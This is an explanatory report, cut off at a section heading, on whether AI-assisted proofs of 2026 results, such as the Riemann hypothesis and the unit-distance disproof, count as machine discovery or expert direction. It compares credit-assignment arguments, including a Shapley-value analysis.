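# Do AI-assisted proofs checked in Lean show machine discovery or expert direction?

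## How an AI-assisted proof is made

An AI-assisted proof is a mathematical proof that a person and an AI system found or wrote out together, or that an AI system produced almost by itself. Computers have helped mathematicians for decades, mostly by calculating. Since 2025, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have also produced new arguments. In 2026 they contributed to proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the prime numbers. Nearly all of these proofs also have a version in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. People have since argued less about whether the proofs are correct than about whose achievement they are.

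### Conjectures and proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe is true but nobody has proved. A proof is a chain of steps ending with the statement to be proved, where each step follows from definitions, earlier steps or theorems already proved.

The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This suggests that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Checking a million cases would not prove it, because the claim covers infinitely many. The proof uses the gap between one square and the next, (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which is the next odd number in the list. The claim holds for n = 1, and because of this gap it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, so it holds for every n. Noticing the gap is the decisive idea, because the other steps are routine and depend on it.

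A conjecture can also be false, and one counterexample is enough to disprove it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge is a mathematician at Harvard and at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

### What a model does with a problem

A large language model (from here on, a model) continues a given text, called the prompt, one short piece at a time. It learned to do this from an enormous body of writing, including research mathematics. When prompted for a proof, it writes something that looks like one, but nothing in the process guarantees that the proof is correct. The result may be right, wrong, or wrong with good parts.

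The simplest way of working is therefore a conversation between the model and a person who can tell the good parts of its answers from the bad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, who works on optimization theory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), did this in October 2025. His problem dated from 1983, when the Russian mathematician Yurii Nesterov devised a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function. Nobody could prove that the method always settles on that point instead of overshooting it back and forth forever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and looked useful. He checked each attempt and put the sound parts into the next prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full proof.

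A second method suits problems whose answers can be scored, such as fitting as many points as possible into a grid under some restriction. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a model write short programs that construct candidate answers, then varies the programs over many rounds to look for better answers. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in the first half of 2025. According to Quanta Magazine, it slightly improved on the best known answer for 23 of them and matched it for 36.

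The big results of 2026 mostly came from agents. An agent is a copy of a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code. Large runs use many agents at once. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one such run, from August, in unusual detail. Over a day and a half, one copy of Claude coordinated about 60 others, which ran 2,400 computer commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and tested their guesses against known numerical data. Two of the 60 developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 supplied ideas to those two. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. Thirteen checked the arguments, and the last two helped to write the paper.

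### What a proof assistant is

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. To put the odd-number claim into Lean, somebody first writes the formal statement (for every natural number n, the sum of 2i + 1 over i from 0 to n − 1 equals n²) and then the proof, which a small core of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects. The proof may draw on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts vet. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) recounts that in 2014, when Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the best-known living mathematicians, suggested that computers might one day check papers in place of referees, his fellow panellists were incredulous. For years the work was also very slow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recalls that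 when Tao wanted a Lean version of a theorem he had proved with three colleagues, it took a team of volunteers to fill in the details. The ratio of a formal proof's length to the human proof's length, called the de Bruijn factor, can be large. Models now do much of this formalization, and length is less of an obstacle for them. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. Lean checks a proof but not its origin, so the check cannot by itself settle who found what.

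### Six stages

Working out who did what requires dividing the work into parts. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide mathematical research into creating and selecting questions, developing theories for approaching them, and finding and proving the answers. They thought that most of the important work in modern research lies in the first two parts, but set out to test AI systems only on the third because it is the easiest to specify and measure.

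That division is too coarse for the disputes of 2026, many of which fall within the third part. Some people credit the person who picked the method, while others credit the model that found the trick. This report therefore uses its own six-stage division to assess every case that follows.

1. Choosing the problem. Somebody decides that a question is worth the effort and might now give way. With a famous conjecture this takes little insight. With a lemma deep inside a larger work it can take a lot.
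2. Choosing the line of attack: which tools to use, which easier version to try first, which partial result to pursue and which to drop. When a specialist makes these choices during the work, or picks the problem in the first place, the term for it here is expert direction.
3. Finding the decisive idea, such as the gap between squares in the example above. Long proofs may have several.
4. Working out the details. Every estimate and every special case has to go through, and in a hard theorem this can fill hundreds of pages.
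5. Checking. Traditionally the author does it first, then colleagues and referees. For most of the cases here Lean does a large share of it.
6. Explaining why the proof works, in a form that other mathematicians can learn from and reuse. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced three results in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups that would try to understand them. That amounts to handing over proofs with the sixth stage still to do.

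Ryu chose the problem, decided which fragments to keep, and checked the proof himself ("I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine). Many of the steps came from ChatGPT. From his account, it is hard to tell which of these was decisive, or whether it would have been noticed without his selection.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford also found it hard to say who deserved credit for a proof. He and two colleagues wanted to understand the ways of fitting a sphere into certain higher-dimensional spaces. Working with researchers at Google DeepMind, they first had a system that runs on Google's Gemini model prove a simple case. The proof was clear enough to show them a structure they had not seen, which they used to work out how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the system filled in the details. The fourth stage therefore belongs mostly to the model and the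 second mostly to the mathematicians, while the third lies somewhere between them. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked. He believed he would have found the proof himself given enough time, but then said he was not sure.

The stages also do not always come in order. Five mathematicians had AlphaEvolve search families of permutations (the ways of shuffling a deck of cards) for regions that were as complex as possible by one particular measure. After deciphering the short program it produced, they saw that the regions were cubes in many dimensions, a pattern they found before anyone had thought to look for it.

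### Three meanings of credit

Even when it is clear who did which job, "credit" can mean at least three things. A person may have done something without which the result would not exist, may have had the idea, or may be responsible for the proof's correctness, and so for repairing or withdrawing it if somebody finds a mistake.

Ordinary mathematics already distinguishes between causing a proof, having its main idea and being responsible for its errors. Suppose a supervisor gives a doctoral student a question and a method she expects to work. The method fails, but the student finds a different trick, proves the theorem and publishes it alone, using a small lemma the supervisor suggested. A reader later finds a gap in the lemma. The supervisor helped cause the theorem, since it would not exist without her, but the idea was the student's. The student also has to fix the gap, although he did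 not create it, because he published the paper under his name. Few mathematicians would think that one of these three facts decides the others.

Put a model in the student's place and the same three questions come up, with less agreement on how to answer them. Somebody who types a single sentence may have caused a theorem without having had any idea in it. The decisive step may appear in a model's output before any person has thought of it, and "the model had the idea" will mean no more than that here; whether machines have ideas in some richer sense is not something these cases can settle. What a model cannot do is sign a paper or retract one, so answering for the proof falls to a person or a company, though a Lean check makes the burden much lighter. OpenAI itself treated attribution and accountability for correctness as separate concerns when it announced ten results in the summer of 2026,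 according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*

### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from seven cases from 2026. One is a test, one formalizes a theorem that people had proved long before, and the other five are new mathematics.

- February, First Proof. Eleven mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had kept off the internet, and Abouzaid and colleagues invited anyone to try AI systems on them. Models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.
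- May, the unit-distance conjecture. This is an AI result on a question that Paul Erdős raised in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart.
- August, the zeta-zero bound. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that certain zeros of one function, the zeta function, all lie on a single line; mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.
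- September, Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic published a complete computer-checked version of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s.
- September, Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved a million-dollar problem about the equations of fluid flow, and, as Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, noted, the news came with accusations from Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems with Alpöge. The approach itself came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American.
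- October, the mass release. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, by the count in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, the company told the public, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported.
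- November, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a Lean proof that he had found with Claude, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### Three views

Some people see machine discovery here because they think the AI system supplied the decisive idea and the proof, while people did little more than set the problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* fits this view, since it presents the October results as "produced by" an internal model. Others see experts using a powerful tool. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that the AI could not have done it without Alpöge's extensive guidance. Still others would give most of the credit to the earlier mathematics the models drew on and to the people who still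 have to make sense of the proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects that work to be "arduous" for the Riemann hypothesis (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

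## The view that the machine made the discovery

Claims of machine discovery vary in strength, and OpenAI makes the strongest. When OpenAI (2026) announced the unit-distance result in May, it said AI had "solved autonomously" a prominent open problem for the first time. It added that the model was general-purpose, and had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. In September OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes proof as "produced by an internal OpenAI system". The wording seems to get weaker where a person had the idea. In a November item on the Standard Model of particle physics in OpenAI's *Science*, GPT-6 Astra only "helped turn the idea into a detailed proof".

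Anthropic makes a more modest claim, writing that the zeta-zero bound shows how models can "extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas", though the same post credits one step to Claude alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, is more interested in ability than in credit. He argued that until November one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval and splits the credit in the title, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

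Some mathematicians also hold this view, at least about the unit-distance result. Nine of them checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) introduce the theorem as "due to an internal model at OpenAI", the usual way mathematicians attribute a theorem. Each of the nine also commented separately. Daniel Litt called it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself. Arul Shankar concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, saw "no human intervention" between giving the model the problem and getting the solution.

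### The decisive idea

The main argument is that whoever supplies the decisive idea of a proof is its discoverer, and in some of these proofs the model supplied that idea, so the model discovered them.

The mathematics behind the unit-distance proof makes it the best case for the second premise. Erdős's best arrangement of n points, the one with the most pairs a unit apart, was a rescaled square grid. Each grid point can be treated as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers (a Gaussian integer). The squared distance between two points is then a sum of two squares, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49. If the grid shrinks until the square root of such a number becomes length 1, many pairs end up one unit apart. Multiplying together primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, gives numbers that can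 be written as these sums in more ways, so Erdős used more and more of these primes. He got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

The model kept the primes fixed and replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number fields, which are number systems made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. It let the field's degree (its size) grow without limit. Each fixed prime then splits into more factors, which produces more differences of length 1. If f is half the degree, the construction has at most A^f points and at least about B^f unit pairs, where A and B do not depend on f. When B is larger than A, n points have at least about n^(log B / log A) unit pairs, and that exponent stays above 1 as n grows. Two quantities that grow with the field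 could have made the argument fail, but number theorists already knew of infinite towers of fields that keep both small enough. Will Sawin, another of the nine, later refined the argument to reach an exponent of 1.014.

Letting the degree grow was the decisive idea, and people had good reason not to pursue it. Sawin points out that repeating Erdős's calculation with any fixed larger field gives Erdős's bound again. Nothing in that calculation suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He thought of growing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" and made no progress. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks a human discoverer would have needed an unlikely combination: time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, faith in other number fields,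 and a good knowledge of the theory behind those towers.

The change of approach appears in the model's written reasoning, its chain of thought. There the model suggests that the enormous degree of some configurations might be a source of counterexamples, and that number fields "deserve a closer look". Shankar reports that most of the text is spent trying to build a counterexample. The model goes through many ideas quickly and becomes methodical once it reaches the crucial one.

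Deciding who had an idea requires a record of who said what, and the record here is fairly good, though it comes from OpenAI, which published an abridged version. The nine mathematicians could check the proof, but presumably had to trust the company that the model generated it "in one shot". Such claims from OpenAI have not always been reliable. According to the essay *A Discovery by Accident?*, an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and Bloom found that it had only located solutions already in print. Because Bloom caught that error, his decision to put his name to the attribution in May is some evidence that it is correct.

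The value of the idea is harder to settle. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He guesses that the set is fairly short here, telling them to look for a counterexample, generalize the grid, and let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. He expects that a 2010s proof of a related Erdős problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need considerably more hints. Melanie Matchett Wood goes further, believing that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to find one a month earlier and worked for as long as they spent reading the model's. But she adds that nobody had any particular reason to try. This makes the idea look less deep, but it hardly makes anyone else the discoverer, since looking for a counterexample at all was a large part of the achievement, and the model put its effort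 there.

The answer is different in other cases. In an account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him. If so, the argument from the decisive idea supports shared credit at most.

### Prompts with no mathematics in them

Some of the prompts contained no mathematics, so proponents of this view argue that the mathematics in the resulting proofs came from the model. Their usual example is the zeta-zero run, in which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and afterwards mostly sent encouragement.

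This is true of the prompt, but people can also steer a run after it starts. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed useful insights from one group to another, which may be why Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents "autonomous" and also places them under the mathematicians' direction. People's mathematics can also enter a model through training, before anyone writes the prompt. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been putting his own drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, asked the company whether its model had trained on them, and by his account, which Willison quotes, he got no answer. OpenAI has since said that it used no specific user data to solve the problem, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his sessions helped to improve its models.

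People also choose which outputs to keep. Litt observes that the best autonomous results so far came from running models on whole lists of problems, some of which they solved. Wood warns that a published success does not show all the times a model's purported proof was wrong. Somebody who picks one good proof from among a hundred bad ones has contributed something, even if the prompt was a single line. OpenAI later measured how often its models solve the unit-distance problem with different amounts of compute, which gives some idea of the odds on that problem but not on the rest of the batch. The objection is weaker when Lean checks the proofs, because no expert then has to read the failures.

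### Famous problems

The defenders of machine discovery also argue that choosing these problems took no insight. The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem are on a published list of problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The unit-distance problem was nearly as prominent. Erdős had offered $500 for it, and in April, a month before the result, Bloom included it in a blog post called "Top 10 Erdős Problems". On this view, someone who copies a well-known problem into a prompt has no share in the discovery.

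That seems right about the person who copies a problem from a list. Erdős still gets credit for a good question, and *A Discovery by Accident?* stresses that the model overturned his answer but depended entirely on his question. The argument also applies to a limited range of cases. Litt notes that many people in his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long research programs rather than single problems, so there is often no list to copy from.

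The argument fails when the exact form of the question was a clever choice. Gowers had thought a little about the unit-distance problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. If somebody had asked the model for a counterexample, that request alone would have been a valuable hint, and choosing the most famous problem in the field would no longer have been neutral. A question can also have easier and harder versions. The official Navier–Stokes problem has versions that allow a smooth outside force on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole, and Scientific American reported that many experts imagine the problem without such a force. A person who had spotted the loophole and directed the model to it would deserve part of the credit. OpenAI says it gave all the official versions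 to different groups of agents, so on its account nobody had to spot the loophole.

### The student and the supervisor

We credit a doctoral student who finds a proof, even if the supervisor suggested the topic. A model's relationship to the person who prompts it is roughly like a student's to a supervisor, so we should credit the model too. This argument is appealing because it applies an existing rule consistently and needs no new one.

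This view assumes that a model can receive credit, and the most serious objection is that a model generates text without regard to truth. *A Discovery by Accident?*, which deals with the unit-distance proof, gives the fullest version. It argues that a language model recombines fragments of what it has read according to how they tend to go together, with no internal representation of whether the result is true. We call the result a hallucination when the model joins a famous name to the wrong birthday, and a discovery when it joins three techniques from number theory and the combination happens to be valid, but the process is the same. A human mathematician also recombines old ideas, but has a sense of which combinations to trust. According to this objection, the model cannot aim at truth, so it deserves no credit for reaching it. A coherent chain of thought does not answer the objection,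 because false statements can be coherent too.

The author admits that the one-shot generation of the proof is the hardest fact for this reading to explain, because it rules out the simple explanation that one of thousands of attempts eventually succeeded. But the author argues that one shot need not mean one attempt, and that producing a truth is different from recognizing it.

The usual reply is that a checked proof is the same proof whatever produced it, and nobody asks about an author's state of mind before accepting a theorem. This is decisive about whether the theorem is true. The unit-distance conjecture would be just as false if the counterexample had come from a random number generator. But the reply settles much less about credit, because if dice rolls happened to spell out a valid proof, we would not say that the dice had discovered it.

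The evidence favours the view that the model was more like the student than the dice. Shankar describes the reasoning as a search that drops most ideas quickly and slows down at the right one, which is hard to explain as blind luck. The essay gives no experiment to support its claim that nothing in the model tracks truth. Its strongest point was that the nine mathematicians did all the checking, but this is not true of the later cases. In the zeta-zero run, by Anthropic's account, agents refereed each other's arguments, searched for counterexamples, went through 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. A model can also use Lean to check a formal proof before any person reads it. The author had left open what would happen once models could reliably check their own work as well as generate it, and by the autumn that question had largely been answered.

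The comparison with a student supports the claim that the model had the decisive idea, but unlike a student, the model cannot take responsibility for the proof.

### What the view predicts

If models are already making discoveries, expert direction should matter less over time. Gowers comes close to saying this. He bets that progress will not plateau soon, and that AI will soon solve many problems that nobody can explain away as easier than they looked. He also expects models to become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, work that people now keep for themselves. OpenAI was more reassuring in May, when it wrote that expertise "becomes more valuable, not less", because people would still choose the problems and interpret the results.

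Forecasts have moved in the direction Gowers expects. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and shortly before the proof was announced, that had moved up to 2035. Within about a week of the announcement, the chance on one betting market that somebody settles P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thinks the jump was an overreaction.

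The unit-distance proof in May 2026 needed less expert direction than the Riemann hypothesis did in November, when Marcus could still quote the AI researcher Christian Szegedy saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". But the Riemann hypothesis was far harder, so the two cases cannot show whether the need for expert direction is rising or falling. A fairer test would give the same problems to successive models and count how many of Gowers's hints each one needs. If the holders of this view are right, that number should fall with every release.

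## The view that experts directed a powerful instrument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized inflated claims about AI, thinks the Riemann proof depended on an expert. Two days after the announcement he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but he objected to the belief of many people on social media that AI had done it alone. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have. Marcus argued that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, rather than typing "Solve Riemann" and waiting for an answer, and that "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts drove a deeply collaborative process".

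In support, Marcus quoted Christian Szegedy's remark that Alpöge had made all the right "(life) choices". The word "life" makes this a claim about more than good prompts. In his announcement, which Borretti (2026) partly reproduces in *Re*, Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, so he tried to learn every tool he might one day recognize in the problem. He later went to work for the company that makes Claude. On this reading, his contribution began years before the first prompt, and a novice could not have reproduced it by copying his wording.

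Some mathematicians describe their own work with models in similar terms. Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité uses them to find references, suggest approaches and prove things, and sees no reason why a machine should be allowed to prove a lemma but not the main theorem. But he also writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that models "still need considerable supervision". When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, since their errors are not independent.

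In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China starts from the principle that AI is a tool. When evaluating a paper as human research, Guo would give no credit for any part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author worked it out by hand. The author would get credit for what remains: choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

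Idrissi's supervision is mostly checking, and Lean now does much of that. Guo's list supports this view better, because a proof checker does not choose problems or create concepts.

Marcus's evidence shows that Alpöge guided the work, but not that the work needed his guidance. Marcus adds that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, no human would have needed to guide the process, but this assumes that the guidance was needed. He also writes that, so far as he has heard, the proof has introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge disagrees, calling one of the two ideas he started from "new and shocking". If the proof did introduce nothing new, there would be less discovery for Alpöge to have directed.

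### Chalk, telescopes and Deep Blue

How much credit a user deserves depends on the tool, and John D. Cook, a mathematical consultant and blogger, compared Claude to chalk. In July, after Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and Claude answered that nobody had found a counterexample. Cook (2026) remarked in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* that Claude did not know it had solved the conjecture, and that it had not solved it, because it was "an inanimate tool in the hand of a mathematician".

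Claude's ignorance is irrelevant, since a mathematician who lost her memory would still have proved her theorems. The comparison with chalk also doesn't fit the counterexample. The conjecture is that if a polynomial function's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the function stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function must undo it. The counterexample is a function made of three polynomials. Its determinant is always −2, yet it sends two different points, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nothing can undo it. A patient student can check this by hand. The hard part was finding the polynomials, and chalk does not help anyone search for them. Cook does not discuss how much of that search Claude did.

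On this view, the AI is better compared to a telescope. Galileo could not have seen Jupiter's moons without one, but nobody gives the telescope a share of the discovery, because Galileo decided where to point it and worked out what the moving dots were. An instrument can be indispensable and still earn no credit if the user supplies the judgment. Alpöge seems to have exercised this kind of judgment. By his account, he had decided to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem and guided Claude to the right setting for the real one.

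But Claude, unlike a telescope, can suggest what to try next. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the example Alpöge chose to impress other mathematicians is Claude's suggestion about the size of one of the proof's main constructions. A tool that makes such suggestions has taken over some of the judgment we credit to Galileo.

Some experts who direct models also decline the credit. In October OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical zeros of relatives of the zeta function would have badly disturbed the expected pattern of the primes. Ben Green of Oxford then got a simpler proof by talking with OpenAI's Astra model, and Tao called it "particularly elegant". Green said that "no human originality is claimed", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He may be too modest, since it takes an expert to know which simplification is worth having.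 But his opinion carries more weight than an outsider's because he took part in the whole conversation.

Marcus makes a comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He means that both were amazing uses of brute force on a special task, and that Deep Blue's success did not generalize to much else. Buckmaster made the same comparison for the Navier–Stokes proof, but Scientific American explained that he meant nearly the opposite, that the proof marked a major change in how people think about machine intelligence.

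The comparison with Deep Blue does not support Marcus's view on credit, whatever it implies about the future. People built Deep Blue and prepared it for the match, but no grandmaster guided its moves during a game. If Claude were like Deep Blue in this respect, Alpöge's guidance would not have mattered much.

### Without the expert, no proof

The argument behind these comparisons is short. Without the expert there would have been no proof, so the credit belongs to the expert.

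The claim that there would have been no proof without the model is at least as plausible as the same claim about the expert. Experts without AI had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo had, by his own account, worked on it for over a decade. He had a 940-page draft, written without AI, which Vakil posted on the day of Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they found with the help of AI models.

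An invented example shows why neither claim can assign the credit. Suppose the chance of a proof within a year is 1% for the expert alone, 2% for the model alone and 60% for the two together. Removing the model lowers the chance by 59 percentage points, and removing the expert lowers it by 58. Crediting each with the full drop would assign 117 points of credit, when there are only 60 to share.

Game theorists have a standard way to avoid this double counting, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It adds contributors one at a time, credits each with the improvement when it joins, and averages those credits over all possible orders, of which there are two when there are two contributors.

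| Order of joining | Expert's points | Model's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert first, then model | 1 | 59 |
| Model first, then expert | 58 | 2 |
| Average | 29.5 | 30.5 |

The averages add up to 60. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that shares out the whole total, treats interchangeable contributors alike, gives nothing to a contributor who never adds anything, and, when two such problems are added together, gives each contributor the sum of their shares in the two.

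Guo's rule of subtracting whatever AI can reproduce corresponds to the row where the model joins first. The rule is reasonable for Guo's purpose of judging a paper as human research. It would be a one-sided way to divide credit between a person and a machine, because one could equally well start with the expert and give the model 59 points.

The Shapley division accounts for how the expert and the model depended on each other. Together they gain 57 points beyond what they could achieve separately (60 − 1 − 2). Each gets half of that gain, 28.5 points, plus whatever it could have achieved alone. But the gain would be split equally whether the expert found the decisive idea and the model filled in the details, or the other way round. The division also leaves out who is responsible for mistakes.

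The division also depends on who else was available. Suppose there is a second, equally good expert, and that two experts without a model do no better than one. Averaging over the six possible orders then gives the model 40 points and each expert 10, even if the second expert never touched the problem. If there is instead a second, equally good model, and two models without an expert do no better than one, the expert gets 39. This is why Szegedy's remark matters. Alpöge's share stays large if very few people had prepared as he had, because nobody could easily have replaced him, but it is tiny if a hundred number theorists could have guided Claude equally well.

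The expert's share of the credit also depends on what counts as a contributor. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues for including compute. The blogger had spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller result, one part of which took nine days of computation. He guesses that Alpöge's proof took at least 1,000 times as much, though Alpöge has not disclosed the amount. If compute counts as a third contributor, separate from the model and just as necessary, the expert's share falls from about a half to about a third, even though the expert did the same work.

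Nobody has measured the three probabilities for the Riemann hypothesis. People mainly disagree about the model's chance of succeeding alone. If it were 50% instead of 2%, with the other two unchanged, the expert's share would fall from 29.5 points to 5.5. The argument from necessity therefore needs evidence about what models do without experts, which a description of a successful collaboration cannot provide.

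### Does relying on Lean and Mathlib lower the machine's share?

Marcus also points to the human work stored in Lean and Mathlib. Hundreds if not thousands of people built Mathlib over several years, and it contains over two million lines of formalized mathematics. His own conclusion is that success in mathematics may not carry over to biology, business and robotics, which have no comparable library and no equally strict way to check an answer. But the same facts also suggest an argument that the machine deserves less credit for a proof that rests on so much human labour.

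As an argument about the library, this is weak, because human mathematicians also build on work they did not do. A number theorist who cites a difficult theorem from 1970 in one line still gets the credit for her new result. If using other people's theorems lowers the model's share, it lowers every human author's share as well. Since Alpöge and Claude drew on the same library, the argument could at most justify shifting some credit from both of them to the people who built Mathlib, not from one of them to the other.

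The proof is also 17 million lines long, roughly eight times the length of Mathlib. Length is a poor measure of who contributed what, because some of those lines formalize theorems that people had already published, and others may be padding. Marcus cites a length of 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later called that length a joke and bet that most of the proof was unnecessary. Landymore reported that the written version has about 60,000 pages. Still, Mathlib cannot have supplied most of the proof.

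Lean raises a more serious issue than a library of published papers does, because Lean rejects faulty steps. If a model finds a proof by making thousands of bad attempts and keeping the one that Lean accepts, some of what looks like the model's judgment came from Lean.

Whether this happened depends on when Lean came into the work. Claude had already reached the zeta-zero bound and written it up when, by Anthropic's account, it worked with an employee, Eric Easley, on a Lean version, while Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician studied the argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge writes that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the arguments came first, though he may also have used Lean along the way.

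Even if Lean filtered Claude's attempts, people use such filters too. Programmers rely on compilers that reject invalid code, and we still say they wrote their programs.

### The same model in unskilled hands

People who hold this view should expect the same model to fail when someone without the expert's judgment uses it. That prediction is already wrong for mathematics in general. The MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, "with minimal or no intervention by a human mathematician". OpenAI says most of the results it released in October came from a single prompt.

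A narrower prediction is that unskilled users should fail on the hardest problems. The zeta-zero run fits this, since Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got only a partial result. Alpöge got the proof three months later. But models also improved between August and November, and new mathematics appeared. Alpöge's timeline of the proof, as Mowshowitz describes it, starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

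A better test would give experts and novices the same model, the same compute and the same unsolved problems. Without equal compute, a novice with an ordinary subscription might fail only for lack of processing power. Recording why the novices fail would also help. If they stop too early, a few lines of encouragement might replace the expert. If they pursue the wrong partial results, that would support Marcus's view. The Riemann hypothesis is no longer suitable because the proof is public and future models may have trained on it.

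## The view that the credit lies with earlier mathematics and human understanding

Some mathematicians object to dividing the credit between the model and its user because they think other people earned most of it. Their recombination argument is that a model puts together ideas that people published, so the real discoverers are the people who had those ideas. Their argument from understanding is that a proof nobody understands is an unfinished discovery, and the people who explain it complete it.

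The unit-distance result is a good test of the recombination argument because the nine mathematicians who checked the proof also worked out where its parts came from.

### The parts of the unit-distance proof

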